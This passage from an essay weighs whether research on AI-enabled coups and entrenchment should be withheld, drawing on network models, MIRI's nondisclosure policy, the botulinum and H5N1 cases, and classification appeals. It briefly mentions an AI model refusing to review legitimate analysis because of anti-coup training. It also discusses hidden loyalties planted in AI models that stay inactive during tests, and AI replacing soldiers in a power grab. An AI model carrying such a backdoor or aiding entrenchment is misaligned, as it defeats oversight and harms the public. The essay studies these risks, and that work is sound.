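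The other example is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. The agency's director, Allen Dulles, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb a budget without financial controls and did not learn the worst details. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of them, an Army employee named Frank Olson, died nine days later, reportedly after jumping from a hotel window. An internal investigation criticised the team, but the CIA issued no formal reprimand and the experiments continued. After nearly a decade of experiments, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful.

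According to the theory, secrecy helps when an idea could bring a large benefit, a manager would reject it in the open, and a pilot can show whether it works. The organisation also needs researchers whom Joseph and Poznansky call "unscrupulous patriots". They have few qualms about how they do the research but care a great deal about whether the final product serves the country, so they report failures honestly. Even then, the theory predicts that managers will reject a larger share of ideas after secret pilots than after open ones.

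All of this is more about how risky projects get started than how anyone finds the mistakes in them. Engineers can test a satellite by checking whether it returns photographs, but nobody can stage a coup to test a threat model, so a closed group studying entrenchment depends much more on argument. Joseph and Poznansky also think open organisations have the advantage in the later stages of a project, when wider sharing helps to refine it. Their theory supports exploring an alarming idea privately at first, but gives little reason to keep the finished analysis from critics.

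### Zollman's network model

A result from the philosophy of science seems to give private groups a more general defence. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that researchers can sometimes learn more reliably when they see less of one another's results.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment that seems better, and using the new one is the only way to learn about it. They initially put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so the last two try it.

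The new treatment is in fact better, but both get discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each one therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. After hearing both results, the most optimistic researcher has odds of:

(0.66 ÷ 0.34) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.86

Two discouraging results, which would occur 16% of the time, lower the optimist's probability to 0.46. All four researchers are now below one half, so they all use the old treatment and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the optimist had seen only one of those results, the probability would have been 0.56, and the optimist would have continued testing.

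The full model repeats this process over many rounds. In each round, every researcher picks an option, observes the outcome, hears the outcomes of the researchers they are connected to, and updates their beliefs. Zollman ran 10,000 simulations of each of several networks. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member hears from only two neighbours, settled on the better option more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but took much longer. In a ring, a run of bad luck discourages a few people while others carry on testing.

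*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this benefit appears only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The ring also added little in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, it reached the right answer in every simulation, compared with 99.12% for the fully connected network, but took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

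Limiting communication therefore helps when there are few researchers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Entrenchment research has few researchers and little data, so limiting communication might help it. However, Rosenstock and colleagues point to better ways of preserving disagreement. Some researchers can persist with an unpopular theory, or the field can demand more evidence before it abandons one. Both allow everyone to use all the data. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase they dropped from the published abstract. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that preserving disagreement can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Such a delay would matter to a field trying to get safeguards in place before AI systems can replace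 soldiers and officials.

The model also covers only who hears whom among researchers, all of whom gather evidence and report it honestly. It includes no outsiders, and nobody in it can object that the group is comparing the wrong two options. Where accuracy matters more than speed, Zollman recommends limiting information "without making the network disconnected", so that good results eventually reach everybody.

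Members of a closed group working on entrenchment would probably share everything with one another and very little with anyone else. A misleading argument could persuade the whole group at once, as in Zollman's fully connected networks, and no outside finding would correct it. Zollman's model gives more support to having several groups work separately for a while and then compare results, which requires them to disclose their work to one another.

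### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, tried private research for several years. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

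MIRI feared that a better theory of how to direct AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones, and thought it very hard to predict which insights would do so. Its researchers reported that this worry made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI also doubted that outsiders gained much from its half-formed ideas, since many readers misunderstood the papers it had already published.

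In the announcement, MIRI acknowledged that it expected to receive less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and to find it harder to recruit staff and raise money. It planned to work on recruitment but thought it probably couldn't make up for any of the lost feedback.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. In a later strategy update, MIRI mentioned that it had spent several years reorienting and exploring other options.

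This history does not show that secrecy caused the failure. The project began before MIRI announced the policy, it attempted a very hard problem, and Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes. Nobody ran the same project in public for comparison. MIRI published some other work during those years, including new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents, but warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

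The case offers some support for private review, since people inside the project recognised that it was failing and said so publicly. But outsiders who have not seen the research cannot help Soares choose between the three explanations. Non-disclosure also means that, whatever caused the failure, another group could spend years on a similar idea without learning why the first attempt stalled.

Testimony from former staff does not settle whether private review can replace public criticism. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* is by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had posted little about the experience in public, largely out of fear. The researcher left before MIRI announced its policy, so the account can't show how the policy affected research, but it is evidence about whether insiders feel able to report problems, which any private review depends on. Someone replying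 from the standpoint of a former employer accepted that the researcher was truthfully reporting what they remembered, and also worried that responding at all might discourage others from speaking.

### AI systems as private reviewers

An AI system can criticise a withheld paper without another person learning what it contains. In the planted-error studies described earlier, the best AI system caught a far larger share of the errors in psychology papers than human reviewers caught in medical ones. The papers and errors were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even so, a researcher who withholds a paper without first asking several AI systems to review it misses criticism that is easy to get.

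This weakens the argument that errors in withheld work go uncorrected, especially errors that a reader can find in the work itself. For example, an AI system with both the code and a description of the intended calculation could plausibly have noticed the averaging bug in the *AI 2027* model.

AI review is weaker against blind spots that many systems share, such as the omissions that every system in the psychology study missed. Running one model repeatedly does little to fix this, though using models from different developers should help somewhat. Some errors also depend on facts that nobody has written down, such as whether the officers in a particular headquarters would obey an order that arrived by an unusual route. An AI system can ask about those facts, but someone with experience of the headquarters would have to answer.

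Private review is less likely to correct errors that an author is attached to. An author who dislikes an AI system's report can delete it, rephrase the request until the report is favourable, or show colleagues only the praise. By contrast, the critic titotal could publish objections to *AI 2027* whether or not its authors agreed with them.

Independence matters most when the paper concerns the company that built the reviewer. If a researcher withholds an analysis of how an AI company's chief executive could plant a hidden loyalty in its models, and asks that company's model to review it, the executive may control the reviewer's training. The company may also be able to read the draft. The reviewer could be biased without anyone intending it. Forethought recommends training models on rules against assisting coups, and a model trained this way might refuse to examine the passage that most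 needs checking.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that from around 2022, AI companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI clamped down on what their staff could publish and post online. It adds that communications teams can thwart even rigorous researchers if a paper might alarm the public or help a competitor. This is a reason not to assume that a company is indifferent to the results of its model's reviews, though the evidence is about human employees and doesn't show that any company has biased those reviews.

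A researcher could test for bias by planting the same errors in two versions of a paper, one about the model's developer and one about a rival. If the model catches fewer errors in one version, its reviews are suspect. The test would detect accidental or clumsy favouritism, but could miss a hidden loyalty designed to stay inactive during tests. Running a model with downloadable weights on the researcher's own computers keeps the draft from the developer, but does not remove anything the developer trained into the model. Using models from several companies makes it harder for any one company to control the review, though it gives less protection when the paper criticises the whole industry.

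### What closed review would need

Closed review can probably catch most ordinary errors if the reviewers are competent and see everything, including data and code. Reviewers do not always get that much access. Some of *AI 2027*'s early readers, for example, saw only part of the text. The reviewers should also have different training from the author, and some should have nothing to lose if the conclusion is wrong. An author is badly placed to choose such people alone.

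Someone other than the author should keep a written record of the objections and replies. The commission on Iraq had government documents to work from, but later investigators of MKULTRA had far fewer because Gottlieb had destroyed the files on the verbal order of the CIA's director, Richard Helms.

Reviewers also need to be free to say publicly that they disagree with a paper, even if they have promised not to reveal why. Anyone who uses the paper to make a decision should receive the objections along with it. Otherwise a minister may read a confident private memo without learning that two of its five reviewers rejected the central claim. These practices would give reviewers some power to challenge errors an author is attached to, because the author could no longer hide an objection from readers by ignoring it.

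Kantrowitz's account of slow decline is a reason to set a date when secrecy ends unless someone renews it. Teller, a physicist in the nuclear weapons programme, wanted to protect precise technical details related to military operations, but he also proposed a limit on how long information could stay secret (*Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*, 1989). The rules for secrecy can usually be public from the start. Conjecture, an AI safety organisation, published its internal policy on hazardous information partly so that others could hold it to account.

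Kantrowitz also proposed a check that keeps the classified work secret. Governments would fund small public research programmes on the same scientific questions, run by people with no access to the secrets. For missile defence, the public researchers would study whether decoys could fool the defences, without learning which decoys the military had designed. Similarly, historians and lawyers could study in public how emergency powers have escaped legislative control, while a closed group analyses how someone might exploit them with AI. If the public team finds that courts usually stopped such attempts and the closed group has assumed they would not, the closed group will learn of a possible mistake that its own reviewers may all have missed.

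## Why claims of danger are hard to test

People who review a withheld paper usually check whether its analysis is right, but they may never check whether the paper was dangerous enough to withhold. An author can misjudge the effects of publishing an analysis as well as how a government might fall. For example, an author might sincerely believe that publishing a paper would be disastrous when every general already knows the route to power it describes.

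Calling a paper dangerous means claiming that reading it would help a would-be autocrat enough to outweigh the paper's benefits to everyone else. A reviewer can compare the steps a paper describes with history and law, but has no record of what plotters did after reading similar papers.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge supported secrecy norms when entering AI safety but turned against them after seeing how they worked in practice. In a 2023 essay, Millidge argues that people make too many claims of danger because they gain status from these claims and lose nothing by making them too freely. Claiming to have a dangerous idea implies both a powerful idea and the conscience to keep quiet about it. Because the idea stays hidden, nobody can show that it is wrong, old or harmless. Millidge compares this to a market in which nobody can bet that a price will fall.

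People who sincerely believe an idea is too dangerous to pursue can also mislead themselves, because they have little reason to test it or to spend days searching the literature for it. Millidge recalls many occasions when people described an idea as extremely hazardous and it turned out that other researchers had published it years earlier, with mixed results. Failed experiments are hard to publish, so an idea that seems missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students have already tried and abandoned. Someone who never learns of these earlier attempts will conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to find.

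Millidge accepts some secrecy, and would generally not share a new technique that made training AI models a hundred times faster. But Millidge proposes that people call an idea hazardous only when they have strong evidence that it advances AI capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference does, works in real systems at scale, isn't already known in the field, and has no use for safety.

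One reader objected that these conditions would miss early work on a breakthrough. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, inventing rocket fuel would be a step towards a rocket even though it would not improve any aeroplane. The reader added that the hazard depends on who is speaking, because people usually ignore a stranger who happens to have the right idea but may listen to the keynote speaker at a major conference.

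Millidge relies on personal observation of technical AI safety and does not count how many claims of danger were false. The ideas Millidge eventually heard may also have been unusually harmless, because people are probably more willing to reveal an idea once they have begun to doubt it.

False alarms can outnumber real dangers even if nobody is seeking status. Suppose 5 of every 100 ideas in a field are dangerous, and authors recognise 90% of these but also mistake 20% of the harmless ones for dangerous. They would withhold 4.5 dangerous ideas and 19 harmless ones, so about four in five of the withheld ideas would be harmless. These figures are invented, but false alarms easily outnumber real dangers whenever real dangers are rare. Authors could learn to raise fewer false alarms if they found out which of their alarms were false, but secrecy makes it hard for them to find out.

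### Claims about political danger

Parts of this argument also apply to research on entrenchment. Knowing how someone could overthrow a government sounds at least as impressive as knowing how to train a better model, and hiding the analysis prevents a rebuttal just as effectively. It is less clear how much status people in the field gain from secret work, since the field's most prominent work is public.

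Political claims are much harder to test than technical ones, because nobody can stage a coup to check a threat model. Secrecy therefore does less harm to political analysis in one respect, since no decisive test was possible anyway. But secrecy restricts everything the field has to rely on instead, including argument, historical comparison and the knowledge of people who have worked inside the institutions.

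Millidge's argument also relies on the size of the machine-learning field. So many people work on AI capabilities that somebody has probably already tried any simple idea. Few people write about AI-enabled coups, so an idea is more likely to be new to the literature, though heads of state and generals may already know it. An author can at least search the published work on past coups for the idea, which takes some time but doesn't disclose it.

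Researchers could also run partial tests. They could give one group of former officials a withheld paper along with public sources and a capable AI system, and give another group everything except the paper. Judges who didn't know which group had the paper would then score each group's plans. If the plans were equally good, the paper would probably add little to what a plotter could already find.

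Such a test would have weaknesses. A plan that impresses judges might fail in practice, volunteers might not try as hard as real plotters, and every trial would show the paper to more people. But it would include a comparison group. Without one, even very alarming plans from people who had read the paper would be weak evidence that the paper is dangerous, because they might have produced the same plans without reading it.

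### Botulinum toxin "type H"

In one case from biology, scientists had to wait years for the material they needed to test a claim of danger. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years, in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack. The team called the new toxin type H and reported that no available antitoxin could neutralise it.

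The scientists who found a new botulinum toxin proposed withholding its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make a weapon before a treatment existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed, and planned to publish the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin. The journal's deputy editor saw no negative effects apart from the delay, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

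Other specialists had doubts they could not check. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the journal that the experiments did not establish a new type, and that other laboratories could not evaluate the claim without the materials. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School suspected that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, and doubted that the sequence alone would pose any threat. Rummel repeatedly asked Arnon for the sequence. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), Arnon responded by suggesting a Google search for Iran and botulinum toxin.

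Arnon was also slow to share the bacterial strain that produced the toxin, which government scientists wanted to use to test the stockpiled antitoxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011. Officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting in May 2012. That September, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences if the talks stayed unproductive. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

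The federal government had not recommended withholding the sequence. California's health department had told the media otherwise, and corrected this in April 2014. Arnon had encouraged the journal's editors to write an editorial supporting the decision. He knew that anyone could request the sequence under the state's public records law, and thought a leading journal's backing would help if legal questions arose.

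Other laboratories answered the main question less than a year after they got the strain. In December 2014, NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice in CDC experiments. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, as Rummel had suspected. Johnson, whose requests for access Arnon's team had denied, co-wrote the study that followed. Its lead author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, but she called this explanation a guess.

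The original concern had some basis. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019), which Arnon co-wrote, accepts that existing antitoxin neutralises the toxin, though less potently than it neutralises a familiar type.

None of these accounts describes anyone harmed by the delay, and a treatment already existed. But for more than two years, the government did not know whether its stockpile would work. Rummel pointed out that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients poisoned by the toxin. Scientists also had to sequence the gene again. The consequences would have been much worse if the claim of danger had been correct, because the teams best able to develop a treatment would have started years late.

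The condition for releasing the sequence was also partly circular. The journal was waiting for a treatment to exist. One already did, but the scientists who could discover this were still waiting for the strain.

The case supports sharing material with qualified critics more strongly than it supports publishing everything. The CDC could have tested the antitoxin without a public sequence if it had received the strain in 2011. One of the journal's reviewers advised against publishing the paper without the sequence, but agreed that immediate release was too risky and suggested waiting a year or two. Government scientists published the sequence 14 months after the original papers, when they already knew of the CDC's early results. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the California team for taking the risk seriously, but thought other laboratories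 should have received the strain sooner and the sequence in confidence.

### How secrecy affects belief

Untested claims of danger would do less harm if people discounted information they could not check. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) found that people tend to think better of information when they believe it is or was secret.

In their first experiment, researchers asked 97 Americans recruited online to act as a State Department adviser and say whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. Participants received one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each politician. The researchers told some participants that the favourable facts were secret, and others that the unfavourable ones were. Average support on a five-point scale was 3.01 when the favourable facts were secret and 2.53 when the unfavourable ones were, according to *how secrecy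 can distort data* (2013), a press account of the research.

In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. The researchers varied which paper appeared to have been secret. Students rated the council's paper 8 out of 11 for quality if they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public. For both papers together, the averages were 7.46 and 6.93 (Richey 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). The overall gap is only about half the gap for the council's paper, so the label probably made little difference to ratings of the State Department's paper.

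The last experiment used a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' summary from The New York Times. People who believed the memo had been secret thought it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the officials who relied on it had made wiser decisions. If this applies to research on entrenchment, a government might get more credit for a policy by saying it rests on secret analysis.

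The differences are modest, and the participants were not experienced officials. Trusting a secret document may also be sensible. Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read their work. One of Richey's readers argued that nobody should call the preference a bias without showing that secret information is no more accurate. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the experiments show that secrecy raised people's ratings, but not that people were wrong to rely on it.

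This defence is weaker for withheld research. An official may be franker in a private memo, but deciding not to publish doesn't make a researcher better informed about coups. The participants could also read the documents they were judging, while a minister who hears only that researchers have found a route to power too dangerous to describe has no other information with which to judge the claim.

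Hints about secret findings could also influence the public. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that when unnamed officials selectively reveal foreign-policy secrets, people may infer that a policy is succeeding and become more willing to support military action. Researchers who mention alarming work they can't share might gain support for their proposals in a similar way, even if the work is flawed.

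An argument that nobody has set out is hard to answer, as a dispute about AI evaluations shows. Some people concerned about AI risk thought that publishing detailed results about what AI agents could do would attract investment and speed up dangerous progress. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post, defended publication and noted that opponents had mostly not spelled out their arguments. ARC Evals, the group whose work prompted the post, then published an account of its tests of two leading models, but left out the transcripts and the details of how it had built the agents.

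The post argues that companies take too few precautions when they underestimate their systems, and that published results mostly inform people outside the field, because developers already have a good sense of what the models can do. It puts the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the costs, and calls this a wild guess. The estimate may be badly wrong, but the post gives enough of its reasoning for a critic to identify the mistaken step, which is impossible when supporters of an objection keep it to themselves.

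Supporters of a law against hidden loyalties in AI systems could face a similar problem. If their strongest argument depends on an attack they refuse to describe, legislators have to decide how much to trust them. A company that dislikes the law can dismiss the attack as fanciful, and the law's supporters can't prove otherwise without describing it.

### Whether overcaution can be reversed

Defenders of withholding can accept all of this and reply that wrongly publishing is worse than wrongly withholding, because only publication is irreversible. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) similarly says that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating the hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. It adds that information that clarifies the size of the hazard is therefore very valuable. In the botulinum case,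 which the paper also discusses, caution delayed that kind of information.

The reply depends on somebody reconsidering the decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a paper is dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 100 units of harm. Otherwise, it would do 1 unit of good for every year it is public. The expected losses are then:

- If the author publishes now: 0.05 × 100 = 5 units
- If the author withholds it for *t* years: 0.95 × *t* units

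Withholding the paper for two years while someone investigates would lose 1.9 units, which is better than losing 5. If nobody investigates, withholding becomes the worse choice after about five years and three months, provided the paper would still have been useful for that long.

Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship would put the harm far above 100 units. If the harm were a million units, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of danger would justify withholding the paper for about a thousand years. That reasoning would justify withholding almost any paper on entrenchment, and it depends on a probability that nobody has tested.

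The argument also leaves out the permanent harm that withholding a paper could cause. A withheld paper might have persuaded a legislature to adopt the safeguard that would have stopped a coup. A lasting dictatorship is therefore a possible result of withholding too, so its severity doesn't settle whether to publish. The author has to judge whether publication would make one more or less likely. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* makes the same point about the dispute it addresses, saying that the stakes are serious in both directions and that no option is safe by default.

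The asymmetry is therefore strongest when a paper can wait and its main benefit doesn't depend on the public reading it. A detailed method for planting a hidden loyalty might meet both conditions if companies could fix the weakness privately within a few months. A warning about emergency powers that a parliament will vote on next week can't wait, and its main benefit depends on the public reading it.

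The size of the worst case matters too. Lewis and colleagues thought the botulinum toxin might at worst become a new weapon of terror, and that the benefits of faster testing might justify at least limited disclosure of its sequence. They wanted a stronger case for disclosure where the danger threatened civilisation, as with research on a mouse virus that raised fears of vaccine-resistant smallpox.

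A claim that a paper is dangerous may never be reviewed, especially if nobody has set a date for a review. Authors move on to other work, and newcomers may not know that the withheld paper exists. Much of the evidence that it is harmless would have to come from people who have never read it. Anyone who proposes releasing it also risks blame if harm follows, whereas nobody is likely to be blamed if a legislature never considers a safeguard because the paper was withheld.

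Type H got a second look because its discoverers had announced it in a journal and other scientists kept asking for the strain. If a discovery is never announced, other scientists don't know to ask for it. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who obtained a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, nobody can test those stocks to find out whether the danger was real.

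## Who decides what may be published

Gatekeepers are people or bodies that decide what others may publish, fund or read. The discoverers of botulinum toxin type H and the journal that agreed to withhold its sequence both acted as gatekeepers.

Research on entrenchment has gatekeepers too, though most of them would not use the word. A gatekeeper is accountable for a decision if it passes four tests:

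1. Outsiders can find out who made it.
2. The decider gives reasons.
3. Someone who disagrees can appeal to a different person or body.
4. The decider faces some consequence if the decision was wrong.

A gatekeeper who fails every test may still judge well, but the people affected can't tell, and they have no remedy if the judgement is bad. Gatekeepers can't fully explain why they withheld a coup plan without revealing it, but they can usually say something less specific, such as that a paper describes a method with no known defence and that they will look at it again in a year. They can also face consequences without being punished. For example, a board that often judged badly could lose its authority to decide. But needless withholding must have consequences for the gatekeeper, as careless publication does, because otherwise the safe choice is always to withhold.

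### How today's gatekeepers do on the tests

Five kinds of gatekeeper can stop a paper on entrenchment from appearing. Individual cases vary, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Gatekeeper | Can outsiders identify the decider? | Reasons | Appeal | Consequence of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Only if the author mentions the paper | Rarely public | None | Blame for publishing, little for withholding |
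| Senior colleague | Usually only the author can | Often only spoken | Another colleague | Almost none |
| Funder | The organisation, not always the person | Often brief | Another funder | Little |
| AI company | The company, not always the person | Brief | Mostly inside the company | Bad publicity |
| Government | Usually, if the document is known to exist | By legal category | Review panels and courts | Elections, occasionally sanctions |

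Academics have one reason not to withhold too much. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. This pressure to publish works against the incentive Millidge described, to gain status by hinting at dangerous ideas. It is probably weaker at the nonprofits that produce much of the work on entrenchment, where a private memo may impress an employer as much as a paper would.

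A senior colleague has no formal power over a junior researcher's paper but may be that researcher's next employer or referee. If the colleague says over lunch that a draft should stay private, the researcher will probably comply, and nobody else will know that anyone made a decision. The researcher can ask for a second opinion, but publishing against the colleague's advice is harder in a field of a few dozen people.

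Funders can prevent a paper from being written by declining to fund the research. Lewis and colleagues note that funders in the life sciences increasingly require researchers to release their data, but also have policies on research that others could misuse. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, although research on AI-enabled entrenchment has few public sources of money.

In theory, governments are best suited to decide what may be published, because classification has written rules. However, heads of state are also among the people most likely to plot a coup, and a government that decides which research on coups may be published also controls what people may read about that government.

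### Secrets the public can judge

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument against secret government in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while the principle behind it stayed secret. If someone has to hide a plan because everybody would resist it, the plan probably threatens everybody. A coup fails this test because a general who announced one in advance would be stopped.

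Kant noted that a plan isn't necessarily just if it could succeed after being made public, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. A regime with a loyal automated army could announce its plan to entrench itself and carry it out anyway.

Kant's test applies to the principle behind an action, so it allows some withholding. A research group could announce, without defeating the purpose, that it withholds step-by-step plans for seizing power when nobody has a defence against them. A group that withheld findings because they embarrassed its donors could hardly announce that reason.

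The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), observed that some policies citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details, but that citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about. He argued that a secret may be justified if the decision to keep that kind of secret was itself open to public judgement, which he called second-order publicity. A city can debate whether its police should drive unmarked cars, for example, without publishing a list of the cars. But the debate has to take place, and officials can't just imagine it and conclude that they would have won.

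For research on entrenchment, second-order publicity would mean publishing the rules for withholding work, including which kinds of work they cover, who applies them and how long the work is withheld. A constitutional lawyer who had never seen a withheld paper could then argue that analyses of emergency powers should always be public. A rule to withhold "dangerous work", with no further detail, would be harder to challenge.

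Thompson was writing about governments, and a private citizen who decides not to publish a paper seems to owe nobody an explanation. This is less clearly true of a group that tries to influence what other people publish, or shows its withheld work to officials who write laws. Such a group is helping to exercise public power, so the people subject to those laws have some claim to know how it decides what they may read.

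Publishing the rules does not show whether gatekeepers follow them, so somebody has to inspect the secrets. *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), by the political theorist Rahul Sagar, explains why the public then has the same trouble checking the inspectors. A legislative committee or judge who checks whether a government is hiding something improperly must see the hidden material and keep it secret too. The public therefore can't tell whether these overseers are diligent, have grown too friendly with the officials they oversee, or don't understand what they are reading. Judges also tend to defer to officials on questions of danger because they lack the expertise to contradict them.

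Sagar concluded that unauthorised disclosure is one of the few checks that can work when the official ones fail, but he was uneasy about it. Leakers choose themselves, may be partisan and are often anonymous, so they do badly on the same tests as the officials they expose. A leak of a withheld threat model might also reveal a usable plan along with an unjustified decision.

Overseers can still do some good if their interests differ from those of the people they oversee and if they publish how often the two sides disagree. Two US oversight bodies have left enough of a record to examine.

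### The reversal on the H5N1 papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does. According to World Health Organization figures cited by Lewis and colleagues, 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections since 2003 died. The virus had not evolved to spread reliably between people. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it became contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The US government had paid for the work.

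The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while governments and scientists argued.

On 30 March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. It said that the revised papers did not appear to give anyone an immediate means of doing harm, that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that preparing for a pandemic depended on countries sharing information freely. Both papers appeared within three months.

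The board easily passes the tests of identity and reasons, because anyone could find out who sat on it, how it had voted and why. It also reconsidered its decision within months, a shorter wait than the scientists seeking the botulinum strain had. However, there was no separate body to hear an appeal, and the same board made the second decision at a meeting that government officials had arranged.

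One board member, CIDRAP director Michael Osterholm, objected. He wrote to the National Institutes of Health in April 2012 that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result the board reached. He thought the board had heard too little from experts with no stake in the research. If Osterholm was right, the published votes and reasons give a misleading picture of how the board made its decision. The public learned of his complaint because the letter leaked, much as Sagar's argument would lead one to expect.

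The reversal doesn't show which decision was the mistake. Lewis and colleagues consider the debate over publication largely unresolved. Supporters thought knowing the mutations would help with surveillance, especially since all of them already existed in nature, though not together in one strain. Opponents feared that the published sequences would make it much easier to build a damaging virus, and many thought nobody should have done the experiments.

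The public quarrel over the papers had drawn attention to them before the board met, as Lewis and colleagues warn such quarrels do. The United States later introduced policies for vetting such research before funding it. Earlier review avoids the publicity, but it moves the decision from a board with recorded votes to a funder's office, where fewer people can see it.

### Appeals against classification

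The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) began hearing cases in 1996. Someone who wants a classified American document can ask the responsible agency to review it, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and then take the case to the panel. The panel's members are senior officials from several departments, including State, Defense and Justice. Their decision stands unless the president changes it.

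In its first two decades, the panel released at least part of well over half the documents it ruled on, according to the annual reports of the office that supervises classification. An agency had already refused each of those requests, usually twice. Hostility to secrecy is unlikely to explain the panel's decisions, since its members come from departments that keep many secrets of their own.

It would be a mistake to conclude that agencies wrongly withhold more than half of what they classify. People choose which refusals to appeal, and they presumably choose the ones that look weakest. Imagine 1,000 classified documents, of which agencies should release 100. Requesters appeal 20% of those 100 but only 1% of the other 900, and the panel always decides correctly:

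- Appeals that succeed: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- Appeals that fail: 0.01 × 900 = 9
- Success rate: 20 ÷ 29 = 69%

A 69% success rate on appeal is therefore compatible with an overall error rate of 10%. The success rate could also understate the error rate, because nobody can appeal over a document they have never heard of, and agencies may be least careful with those they expect nobody to request.

The record is also hard to interpret because many of the documents were decades old, so the panel may have found that a danger had passed, not that it had never existed. In addition, a partial release can be anything from a few sentences to a nearly complete document.

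Even with these reservations, the record shows that officials who saw a document often disagreed with its owner about whether to keep it secret. Authors who withhold papers on entrenchment have no comparable panel to review their decisions.

### What AI companies let evaluators publish

In late 2026, two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises and publish their findings, within limits. These evaluators mostly study whether AI systems are safe rather than whether executives might seize power. The terms of this access are still relevant, because evidence about what a company's systems can do and who controls them is also evidence about entrenchment.

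Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls within them.

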